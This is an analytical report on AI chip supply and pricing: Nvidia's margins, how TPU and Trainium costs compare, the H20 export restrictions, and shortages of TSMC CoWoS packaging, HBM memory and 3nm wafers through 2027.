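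The forecast increase in margin from 71.5% to 72.5% suggests that prices will rise about 4% more than costs, if the mix of products stays the same. Since Nvidia expects memory to become more expensive, the total price increase is likely to be larger.

The price buyers pay depends heavily on how Nvidia passes on the cost of memory. If the price of the memory in a $35,000 B200 doubled, the chip would cost $3,600 more to produce. Nvidia's margin on it would fall from 82% to 71% if the selling price stayed the same. Adding only the extra cost would raise the price by 10%, to $38,600, while keeping the 82% margin would raise it by 56%, to about $54,700. Nvidia forecasts a margin of 72–73% for the whole company, slightly below the recent 75%, which suggests that it will pass on the cost with most of its usual margin on top.

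Before the memory shortage, Nvidia's margin fell from 74.6% in the quarter to October 2024 to just over 60% in the quarter to April 2025, because of a new export restriction on the H20, its chip for China. It was back up to 73.4% in the quarter to October 2025. In November 2025 the company aimed to keep its margin in the mid-70s through the next fiscal year, according to *NVIDIA Corp*, Alpha Spread's summary of its earnings call. It did so for the first three quarters of that year.

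### Google's and Amazon's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google gets 2.5 times as much TPP (peak speed adjusted for number format) per dollar from its TPU v6e as Nvidia's customers get from the GB300, and that Amazon gets 1.9 times as much from its Trainium2. For 8-bit arithmetic, the estimates rise to 3.8 and 2.8 times.

However, Epoch AI uses the sale price for the GB300 but only what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners for the other two chips. That payment covers the parts plus the partner's margin, which is usually smaller than Nvidia's. The figure excludes Google's design costs and the profit it earns when it rents out a TPU.

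If Google sold the TPU v6e for 2.5 times what it pays, a gross margin of 60%, a buyer would get the same TPP per dollar as from a GB300. Trainium2 would match the GB300 at a margin of 47%. At Nvidia's chip-level margin of around 80%, both chips would be clearly worse value than the GB300. Measured by 8-bit performance, the break-even margins rise to 74% for the TPU v6e and 65% for Trainium2.

Comparing production costs instead reverses the order. Epoch AI's B200 model, adjusted for the B300's extra memory and a packaging premium of 25–40%, gives a cost of roughly $8,500, while the GB300 sells for around $43,000. At $8,500, the GB300 would provide about twice as much TPP per dollar as the TPU v6e, or about a third more at 8-bit precision. This comparison somewhat favors Nvidia, because Google's cost includes a partner's profit and the $8,500 leaves out the processor that comes with a GB300.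 Still, it suggests that Google's advantage comes mostly from not paying Nvidia's margin, rather than from a chip that is cheaper to make for its speed.

Google still saves money by designing its own chips. A company that needs hundreds of thousands of chips for its own services can spread the design cost across them and avoid most of the mark-up. Outside buyers benefit only if Google chooses to share the saving.

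The TPU's price and sales are also less certain than Nvidia's, because Google publishes neither. For early 2026, Epoch AI started from a forecast of $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue by Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google. It subtracted 40% for networking equipment and assumed that TPUs made up 85% of the rest, or about $5.5 billion. Dividing revenue estimated this way by an estimated price per chip gave about 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000. If the true price is lower than Epoch AI's estimate, the same revenue means more chips and a larger advantage for Google.

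### Have outside TPU sales lowered Nvidia's prices?

Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly to other companies, so buyers can now own an alternative to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's price data do not include these sales yet, so it is too early to say how much of Google's cost advantage goes to outside customers.

The sales have shown no sign so far of pushing Nvidia's prices down. Nvidia plans to raise its prices in early 2027, and in November 2026 it increased its forecast of revenue growth for the next fiscal year from about 70% to 75%. Kress said on that month's earnings call that demand far exceeded supply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Amazon has its own accelerator, yet in August it agreed to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028.

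More expensive memory is for now a better explanation than price cuts for the fall in Nvidia's gross margin from 74.8% to 71.5%, because a company losing customers to cheaper rivals would be unlikely to announce price increases. But a price cut of about 12%, with costs unchanged, would lower the margin by the same amount. Large customers negotiate in private, so some may well have used an offer of TPUs to get a discount. When an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against custom chips, Kress avoided a direct answer, according to Tom's Hardware.

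Competition could have more effect on prices once supply catches up with demand. While Nvidia sells every chip it can make, a customer who switches to TPUs leaves more GPUs for other buyers. If there were spare GPUs, Nvidia would have to compete for that customer, and a gross margin near 75% would leave it plenty of room to cut prices.

### The H20, a slower chip at a higher price per operation

Buyers with fewer alternatives pay more for the same performance. Nvidia made the H20, a weakened H100, for China to comply with American export rules, and H20 buyers paid about three times as much as H100 buyers for each unit of performance. They still spent $12 billion on H20s in 2024 and another $6.5 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates in 2025 dollars.

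Nvidia sold roughly 350,000 H20s a quarter in late 2024 and early 2025. Dividing the spending by that number gives a price of about $12,000 per chip, a little under half that of an H100, for about 15% of the speed. TPP does not include memory, so this comparison may understate the H20's value for inference.

The H20 cost almost as much to make as an H100. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20 as well, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Companies record unsold inventory at production cost, so the write-off allows a rare check on outside estimates. Epoch AI divided the $1.9 billion by its estimate of the H20's production cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, consistent with independent reports of how many were left unsold. At that count, the production cost is about $2,900 per chip, close to the analyst's $3,100 for the H100. For each unit of performance,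 the H20 cost about six times as much to make as the H100.

At a price of $12,000, Nvidia's gross margin on the H20 was about 76%. The margin on an H100 sold for $26,000 was 88%, using the analyst's cost. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia (2025) sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of its earlier charge. If the $180 million was the full production cost of those chips, the margin on them was 72%, close to the 76% calculated from the $12,000 price.

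The total charge for the H20 was $4.5 billion, much larger than the write-off, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. The rest was presumably for parts and capacity that Nvidia had already ordered. Nvidia's gross margin for the quarter to April 2025 was 60.5%, calculated by subtracting one period's published results from another's, and would have been about 71% without the charge. The restriction on the H20 therefore lowered the margin by about 10 percentage points, roughly three times the fall that Nvidia now expects from memory prices.

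Sales in China did not recover. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s. VectorShift's summary of that quarter's earnings call attributes the missing orders to geopolitical problems and stronger competition in China. Nvidia later received American licences to sell the more powerful H200 there, but in the quarter to July 2026 these sales made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, and Kress said their margin was below the company's average.

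## How does advanced packaging limit supply?

Accelerators that use high-bandwidth memory need advanced packaging, and TSMC packages most of them. When TSMC's packaging lines are full, a designer with plenty of finished dies and memory still can't ship more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. TSMC had expanded that capacity almost fivefold in two years, but its customers still wanted more in late 2026.

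### How CoWoS joins logic and memory

The name "chip on wafer on substrate" describes the order of assembly. TSMC starts with an interposer wafer, which has fine wiring and vertical connections through the silicon but no processors. It bonds the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side onto this wafer with tiny solder contacts called micro-bumps. It then cuts the wafer into separate assemblies and bonds each one to a substrate, a larger base that connects it to the circuit board for power and signals. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) calls the two bonding stages chip-on-wafer and on-substrate.

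Capacity figures for CoWoS refer to interposer wafers, which are different from the wafers on which TSMC prints the logic dies. One interposer wafer holds far fewer finished products.

In ordinary packaging, the die sits directly on an organic substrate, whose wires are too wide and too far apart for HBM. One stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has 1,024 data lines, so a Blackwell package with eight stacks needs more than 8,000 lines between memory and logic. Conventional packaging can't fit that many connections into the space, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). ASE, a Taiwanese company that packages chips for other firms, claims that its advanced process fits about 50 times as many connections into the same area as conventional packaging, and more than 200 times as many with silicon bridges.

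A full silicon interposer is harder to make once it is larger than the reticle limit, because TSMC has to print it in several exposures that line up exactly, and a large, thin sheet of silicon breaks and warps easily. CoWoS-L avoids this by replacing most of the silicon with an organic layer and keeping small silicon bridges only where dense wiring is necessary, such as between two logic dies or between a die and its memory. The research firm DIGITIMES expects 54.6% of the high-end cloud accelerators shipped in 2027 to use CoWoS-L, according to udn's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

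### Bigger packages, fewer per wafer

The interposers in TSMC's largest mass-produced packages are 5.5 times the reticle limit, or about 4,700 mm². Only nine squares of that size, each 69 millimetres across, fit in a regular grid on a 300-millimetre wafer, although the wafer's area is about 15 times that of one square. About 40% of the silicon is wasted around the edge.

| Interposer size | Square packages per wafer | Share of the wafer used |
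|---|---|---|
| 2 reticles | 29 | 70% |
| 5.5 reticles | 9 | 60% |
| 9.5 reticles | 5 | 58% |

Rectangular packages can fit somewhat better. A larger package also holds more dies, so computing power per wafer falls much less than the number of packages per wafer. Even so, a designer that moves from 5.5-reticle to 9.5-reticle packages needs almost twice as many wafers for the same number of accelerators.

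Larger chips and additional HBM stacks also reduce how many packages a tool can process in an hour, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026). TSMC plans to reduce the wasted space at the wafer's edges with CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. In a February 2026 report, a broker expected CoPoS to enter production in 2028.

### From wafers to computing power

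Three numbers are enough to estimate how many accelerators a packaging line can produce in a year:

**Accelerators per year = wafers per month × 12 × packages per wafer × yield**

TSMC does not publish the number of packages per wafer, but the DIGITIMES forecast provides a way to estimate it. DIGITIMES expects shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, or 22.3 million. It also expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers. That makes 10.3 finished accelerators per wafer, close to the nine calculated from the geometry above, although the forecast covers packages of many sizes.

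TSMC claims a yield of more than 98% on its 5.5-reticle packages, and as much as 99% for some products, according to TrendForce. The figure of 10.3 packages per wafer already excludes failures, so each wafer would start with about 10.5.

Several estimates put TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2026 at about 130,000 wafers a month. A full year at that rate would give 130,000 × 12 × 10.5 × 0.98, or 16 million accelerators. If each had the GB300's 16-bit speed of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, their combined peak would be 4 × 10²² FLOP/s, equal to that of 40 million H100s. If they could all be connected, they would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in under two hours at 40% utilisation.

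The number of packages per wafer is the weakest part of this calculation. Some CoWoS wafers carry server processors, so a wafer used only for accelerators would yield more than 10.3. A year's output also depends on average capacity, which is lower than year-end capacity while TSMC is expanding. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 a year later, the 2026 average was about 100,000 a month, enough for 12 million accelerators that year.

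Yield also has a large effect. At 80%, a plausible figure for early Blackwell packages, the same 130,000 wafers a month would give 13 million accelerators instead of 16 million. Raising the yield to 98% adds as much output as expanding the lines by more than a fifth. It would also cut the cost of dies and memory lost in failed packages from about $950 to under $80 per good B200. But the 98% figure comes from TSMC, which sells the packaging, and it may not count chips that fail later tests.

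### The first shortage and its easing

According to analysts' figures that Epoch AI uses, TSMC could package only 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. That capacity grew to 35,000–40,000 by the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 by the end of 2025.

Demand absorbed the first of those increases. In late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. As capacity grew during 2025, the four companies' share fell to 80–85%, and Epoch AI concludes that memory replaced packaging as the main bottleneck.

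The figure of more than 90% for all of 2025 comes from a separate Epoch AI calculation. It assumes about eight weeks between packaging and sale, so its "2025" begins around November 2024 and includes the months when packaging supply was tightest. This may explain part of the difference between the two results. Both also depend on estimates of chip sales, yields and packages per wafer.

TrendForce, however, maintained in April 2026 that CoWoS had been in short supply continuously since 2023, according to udn's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺*. The two views could both be right. Epoch AI measures how much of the output four companies took, and a smaller share for them leaves more for others but doesn't mean that any packaging line stood idle. Customers could still be waiting for packaging even if it was no longer the scarcest part.

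The queue also affected who got chips. TrendForce found that Nvidia noticed the shortage early and reserved packaging, wafers, memory and other materials before its rivals did. Google and other companies also had strong demand, but they failed to secure some key parts in time, which limited their output. A chip designer's share of supply therefore depends on when it orders as well as how much it is willing to pay.

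### Prices, tools and tests in late 2026

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, described the company's packaging capacity as "extremely tight" on its July 2026 earnings call (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

In late October, news outlets reported that TSMC might raise the price of its CoWoS packaging by up to 20%. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites TrendForce, which cited supply-chain sources and local media. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* cites the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, which reported a rise of 10–20%, also from supply-chain sources. The sources may well be the same, so the second report adds little support to the first. TSMC has not confirmed an increase.

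TSMC can't expand quickly, because its equipment suppliers are also busy. Equipment that used to arrive in three to six months now takes as many as eight, according to Tom's Hardware. In July, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) had already put the wait at seven to nine months or more. TSMC usually uses its size to negotiate discounts, but this year it reportedly placed its orders at existing prices. Cliff Hou, one of its senior executives, said that by July the company expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated. New plants take about three years to reach full output, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

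Testing could become a separate limit on supply. A Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as a chip of the H100's generation, and a Rubin chip could take up to seven times as long. If so, a tester that handled 100 of the older chips a day would handle 25 to 33 Blackwells, or as few as 14 Rubins.

Counting chips exaggerates the problem, because each Rubin is faster than a Blackwell. At those test times, a tester would check 1.8 to 2.3 times as many Blackwells as Rubins in a day. But Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB300 in 8-bit arithmetic, so an hour of testing would yield 1.5 to 2 times as much 8-bit computing power as it does with Blackwell. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast, so an hour of testing would yield 9–31% less computing power. The test times are unconfirmed, and seven times is the top of the reported range.

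### Installed capacity and forecast demand

TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so every figure in wafers per month is an outside estimate. These include a broker's forecast in udn's *AI 加速器需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預期* and an estimate from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, relayed in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

| Source | Date | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| udn, citing a broker | February 2026 | 140,000 (year-end) | 170,000 (year-end) | |
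| Epoch AI, from analysts' figures | May 2026 | 90,000–110,000 (year-end) | | |
| Chen | July 2026 | | at least 200,000 | |
| AsiaAI.FYI, citing TechNews | September 2026 | 130,000 (year-end) | | 260,000 |
| Asianet Newsable, citing China Times | October 2026 | over 130,000 | 200,000 | |
| Tom's Hardware, citing TrendForce | October 2026 | over 106,000 | 227,000 | |

The estimates may differ partly because of timing. The October estimate of 106,000 doesn't specify a month, and if it is an average for 2026, it is consistent with 130,000 at the end of the year. For 2027, the later estimates are all well above February's 170,000, which fits Hou's account of how much equipment TSMC now needs. At 10.3 accelerators per wafer, the difference between 170,000 and 227,000 wafers a month equals 7 million accelerators a year.

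DIGITIMES forecasts that TSMC's customers will want 2.165 million wafers in 2027, an average of 180,000 a month. This figure measures demand, although it falls in the same range as the capacity estimates.

Comparing capacity with demand suggests that supply will stay tight for much of 2027. If capacity grows steadily from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 200,000 a year later, it will average 165,000, about 8% below the forecast demand. If it reaches 227,000 instead, the average will be 179,000, almost exactly enough. In April, TrendForce similarly expected the severe shortage to ease slightly in 2027. However, demand forecasts have risen quickly this year and could do so again.

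TSMC has not confirmed the monthly wafer figures or the price rise, which come from estimates and press reports. It has disclosed its yields and the sizes of its current and planned packages. On its October earnings call, chief financial officer Wendell Huang described CoWoS demand as strong and said the company would ensure sufficient capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*.

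### Who else can package accelerators?

Intel's EMIB is the closest substitute for CoWoS. It sets small silicon bridges directly into the substrate, while CoWoS-L places them in a separate layer, the interposer, on top of the substrate. TrendForce argues that leaving out the interposer should make EMIB cheaper if its yields are as good, but adds that nobody has fully proved EMIB's performance and reliability at scale.

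In 2026, Intel reported that it had started the first production of 9-reticle packages with EMIB-T, the newest version of EMIB, and had qualified memory from three suppliers, according to udn's *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位*. It plans to spend $2.7 billion on packaging capacity in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028. Intel also said that yields had improved faster than planned, but it does not publish its target, so buyers can infer little about the actual yield.

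Intel says Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco have committed to EMIB. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use it for some Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027 and Google to use it for its TPU v9 in the first half of 2028. Microsoft's agreement, the first that a customer confirmed publicly, did not specify the chips, volumes or dates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*.

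The volumes will be small at first. TecnoAndroid reports that Taiwanese analysts estimate EMIB-T capacity will equal 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028. That would be 7–10% of TSMC's estimated capacity in 2027 and about a sixth in 2028. Customers are evidently worried that even this will arrive late. On the October call, an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would support companies that had chosen EMIB-T and then could not get enough of it. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that Wei indicated it would, but he did not explain where the capacity would come from.

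ASE and the American company Amkor will probably provide more relief in 2027. DIGITIMES expects ASE to reach 45,000 CoWoS-like wafers a month by the end of that year and Amkor 20,000. Most of the growth comes from two server processors, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, rather than accelerators. This helps accelerator supply indirectly, because processors packaged by ASE don't take up capacity on TSMC's lines. DIGITIMES forecasts that demand at the two companies will total 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 figure. If all that work went to TSMC instead, demand there would rise from 180,000 to about 219,000 wafers a month.

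GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, will make silicon interposers for TSMC in New York State under a five-year agreement worth $2 billion (CNA, *GlobalFoundries to make key AI chip component for TSMC*). Volume production will start to increase in the first half of 2028, too late to help with the shortage in 2027. The agreement covers only the interposers, so it does not relieve the limits on assembly, where dies are bonded to them, or on testing.

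TSMC already makes Blackwell dies in Arizona but has to fly them to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor should open a compatible packaging plant in the United States in 2028, and TSMC should open its own there in 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*.

### A small cost that can cap output

Packaging accounts for only about $1,100 of the cost of a B200. If TSMC raised the packaging price by 20% and Nvidia passed on the exact increase, buyers would pay $220 more per chip, or 0.6% of a $35,000 sale price. Even if Nvidia added its usual margin, the increase would be about 3.5%.

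A shortage of packaging can matter far more than a rise in its price. Suppose an interposer wafer holds ten B200s. Packaging them costs about $11,000, and the finished chips together sell for $350,000. If packaging is the only input in short supply, one wafer fewer means ten fewer accelerators on the market, and buyers compete for the rest. Nvidia would pay much more than an extra 20% for another wafer's worth of capacity, so the reported price rise reflects only a small part of its value to the company.

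Packaging affects the price of compute mainly by limiting how many accelerators can be made. It does so only when it is the scarcest input, as it appears to have been in late 2024 and early 2025. In late 2026 TSMC's packaging lines were full again, but high-bandwidth memory was also short, so more packaging capacity would not have produced more accelerators without more memory.

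## How do memory and leading-edge wafers limit supply?

Since late 2025, high-bandwidth memory has probably limited accelerator output more than any other part, and its makers expect the shortage to last into 2028 or beyond. Logic wafers used to be easier to get, because AI companies needed only about a tenth of the leading-edge supply and could take more from phone and PC makers. Wafers became harder to get in 2026, when most new accelerators moved to the same TSMC process. New factories take years to build, so companies that ordered early get most of the supply.

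### How manufacturers build HBM

HBM is a stack of DRAM dies. DRAM is the working memory of phones, PCs and servers, and it stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor. To make HBM, a manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through each die and fills them with copper so signals can pass between layers. The manufacturer then grinds the dies thinner than a sheet of paper and bonds eight or twelve of them on top of a base die, which handles communication with the accelerator.

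HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, 2026). The copper connections and the circuits for a very wide data link take up room that could hold memory cells. Stacking also wastes dies, since one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, 92% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 89% of twelve-layer stacks. As an illustration, the two effects would together triple the area per bit if HBM dies stored half as many bits per square millimetre as ordinary ones and a third of them were wasted.

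Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation in Nvidia's Rubin, and to rise further with HBM4E. HBM4 doubles the number of data lines per stack to 2,048. Nvidia also wants each line to carry about 11 gigabits per second, which memory makers struggle to achieve with acceptable yields. A Samsung executive said in October that later generations will need larger dies with more metal layers, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). A manufacturer that switches a production line from ordinary DRAM to HBM therefore makes far less memory.

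Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply HBM in large volumes. They also make almost all of the world's DRAM. A newcomer would first have to match their manufacturing process, then learn to stack dies with a high yield and pass the tests that each accelerator designer runs before accepting a new memory product. Even the established makers can fall behind. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues reported that Micron was trailing the other two in HBM4. Chinese companies are also trying to make HBM, but American export controls restrict their access to advanced chipmaking equipment.

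### Signs of a memory shortage in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about two-thirds of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2024. Their share reached 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth, although the market had almost doubled in a year, from $18 billion to $35 billion. Nvidia's share rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, partly because each of its new chips carried much more memory.

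Some of this memory would previously have gone to China. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers other than the four designers bought more than a third of the supply, worth about $2.65 billion. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling HBM before American export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million stacks to China that month, which Epoch AI values at $1.3–1.7 billion. In the next quarter, the other buyers' share fell to 15%, or about $940 million. The controls therefore helped the four designers expand, but this was a one-time gain because almost no memory was left to redirect by the end of 2025.

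SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year. Customers had also reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and for the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, according to Epoch AI. This suggests a shortage more directly than the four companies' high share does, since they could buy nearly everything even from suppliers with capacity to spare. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI puts their share at about 90%, while TrendForce's estimates add up to 95%. The 97% figure is less certain than the annual one because it depends on when Nvidia bought the memory it held in stock in January 2026.

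Prices suggest that the shortage became severe only late in 2025. According to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding* (2025), buyers still had more bargaining power when Nvidia opened talks about its 2026 supply in May 2025. In October, TrendForce (2025) reported that buyers had healthy stocks and that HBM contract prices would probably fall in 2026. By December, larger orders for accelerators were pushing HBM prices up.

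### Why HBM prices are rising

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same production lines, so a manufacturer compares what a wafer earns from each:

**HBM revenue per wafer ÷ DRAM revenue per wafer = price ratio per bit ÷ wafer-area ratio per bit**

In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E cost more than four times as much per bit as DDR5, the current type of ordinary server memory. Since HBM takes about three times the wafer area per bit, revenue per wafer was at least a third higher for HBM than for DDR5.

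Ordinary DRAM prices then rose much faster than HBM prices. In January 2026, analysts expected suppliers' revenue per bit of ordinary DRAM to rise by between 54% (Micron) and 116% (Samsung) that year, according to S&P Global (2026). HBM prices could not keep up because the three suppliers set them in annual contracts, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, DDR5 server memory overtook HBM in revenue per wafer, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026). By the formula above, HBM's price per bit must then have been less than about three times that of DDR5.

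Memory makers therefore had less reason to make HBM, so customers have to offer more for 2027 supply. Korean media reported that Samsung asked for $4.50 or more per gigabit of HBM4, compared with roughly $1.50 for HBM3E. For an accelerator with 288 gigabytes, that would raise the cost of memory from about $3,500 to over $10,000. Samsung's figure is an asking price, and final contract prices could be lower.

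TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise by 121% in 2027 (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다*). Analysts cited in TrendForce News' *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) expected contract prices to rise by more than 50%. The two forecasts may be compatible, because the average also rises when buyers switch to more expensive generations. The brokerage KB Securities expects HBM4 to grow from 40% to 80% of Samsung's HBM revenue. TrendForce also expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to keep rising, by 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026.

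Higher memory prices could absorb most of the growth in data-centre budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory and flash storage will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rises by 50%. If so, spending on memory and storage would more than double and spending on everything else would fall by 9%. The 68% figure may well be too high, because that fall is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's forecast of 75% revenue growth in its next fiscal year, even though part of that revenue pays for memory.

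Accelerator designers are looking for ways to use less memory. Nvidia had planned to use twelve-layer HBM4E stacks in Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin, but is now also considering eight-layer stacks and the older HBM4, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). With eight layers instead of twelve, manufacturers could make 50% more stacks from the same number of DRAM dies. TrendForce expects eight-layer stacks to cost 10–20% more per gigabyte, because the cost of each base die is spread over less memory. Each stack would therefore cost 20–27% less but hold a third less data. With more stacks, Nvidia could make more accelerators, but each would have less memory to hold a large model.

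### When the memory makers expect relief

None of the three suppliers expects the shortage to end soon. Samsung has sold all the HBM4 it will make in 2027 and expects supply to remain short in 2028, CNews reports. SK Hynix has sold almost all its DRAM and HBM production up to 2029 and thinks the shortage could last until 2030. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 and cannot yet see when it will catch up with demand, according to VGC's *Memory maker warns shortages will get worse in 2027* (2026). Micron plans to open new factories in 2028, but does not expect them to improve availability or lower prices immediately.

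Suppliers benefit when customers believe these warnings, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. A lawsuit also accuses the three companies of colluding to restrict supply and fix prices, though these are only allegations. Nvidia, which has to buy the memory, similarly expects the bottleneck to last until the end of its 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028, according to CIO Dive. The forecasts for the next year or so are therefore fairly credible, but those for 2030 are much more speculative.

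Weaker sales of phones and PCs will free some memory, but HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would release ordinary DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM, measured in bits. The same wafers would provide only 20–27% of that demand if used for HBM. Chiam and colleagues expected a smaller fall of 10–15%, and a 10% fall would free enough wafers for 8–11% of HBM demand.

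Memory will probably remain scarcer than packaging in 2027. SK Hynix puts demand for HBM at about twice the supply, while the packaging estimates imply a shortfall of 8% at most. The HBM figure comes from a seller and may include orders that customers placed with more than one supplier, but the gap between the HBM and packaging estimates is very large.

### Why logic wafers were easier to get

The four designers used only a small share of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI puts the share at about 11% for the two years, while its more detailed methodology gives 7% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. For the 3nm class in the last quarter of 2025, revenue of $8 billion at $20,000 per wafer implies 400,000 wafers, close to SemiAnalysis's independent estimate of 385,000.

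AI companies could expand by taking leading-edge wafers from other customers. Doubling their share from 10% to 20% would have required only about one in nine of the wafers that went to phones, PCs and other products. But they already bought nearly all HBM, so any large increase in its supply required new production lines.

They could also afford to pay more for wafers, because the logic dies account for only about 3% of a B200's sale price. Customers kept TSMC's lines busy, so supply was limited, but a buyer could get a larger share of it by paying more.

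### The move to 3nm

Nvidia's Blackwell chips use TSMC's 5nm process family, but Rubin uses the 3nm family, known as N3. Google moved to N3 with the TPU v7, Amazon with Trainium3 and AMD with the MI350X. Nvidia's Vera server processor and the network chips in a Rubin rack also use N3. Before these chips, TSMC had mainly used N3 to make phone and PC chips, and Apple probably used more of it than the four accelerator designers combined.

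TSMC's N3 capacity reached 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 but still fell short of demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). Chiam and colleagues expected N3 to run above its official capacity in the second half of the year, with TSMC moving some production steps to other factories. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's C.C. Wei as saying that cloud companies had told him their bottleneck was TSMC's silicon, not electrical power.

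### Will AI take 86% of 3nm output?

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and project that it will take 86% in 2027. Their count includes server processors and network chips as well as accelerators.

TSMC's reported revenue is consistent with the estimate for 2026 but does not prove it. In the third quarter, N3 brought in 33% of wafer revenue and the newer 2nm process 8%, while phones accounted for 21% of total sales, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). If all the 2nm revenue came from phone chips, phones could have accounted for at most 13 of N3's 33 percentage points, or about 39% of its revenue. The remaining 61% or more would include PC processors as well as AI chips.

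Live in the Future cites a much lower TrendForce estimate, that AI takes 36% of TSMC's 3nm capacity. This is weak evidence against the projection because the figure is second-hand and may cover only accelerators or an earlier period.

Forecasts of accelerator shipments suggest there will be enough demand to reach 86%. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that one N3 wafer supports about 6 Rubins or 14 TPU v7s. At those rates, the 26 million high-end accelerators that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027 would need 1.9–4.1 million wafers if they all used N3. TSMC's N3 capacity in mid-2026 was 1.9–2.1 million wafers a year. Some of those accelerators will still use older processes, and TSMC is adding capacity, but AI companies could use most of the N3 supply.

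However, even if N3 capacity grew by a quarter, a rise in AI's share from 60% to 86% in a single year would cut the supply for phones, PCs and everything else by more than half. Some phone makers are moving to 2nm anyway, which makes a cut that large more plausible. The memory shortage makes it less plausible, because a designer that cannot get HBM has little use for more logic dies. AI will very likely take most of TSMC's 3nm output in 2027, but 86% looks closer to the top of the plausible range than to the middle.

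### Wafer prices rise much less than memory prices

TSMC raised prices for some N3 wafers by up to 15% in the second half of 2026 and plans to raise prices for its advanced processes by a further 5–10% by early 2027. These figures are from TrendForce and the bank Nomura, cited by 董 in *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*. TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* relays a similar Nikkei Asia report about 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that customers who want more wafers than TSMC originally allocated them may pay premiums that bring the increase to as much as 25%.

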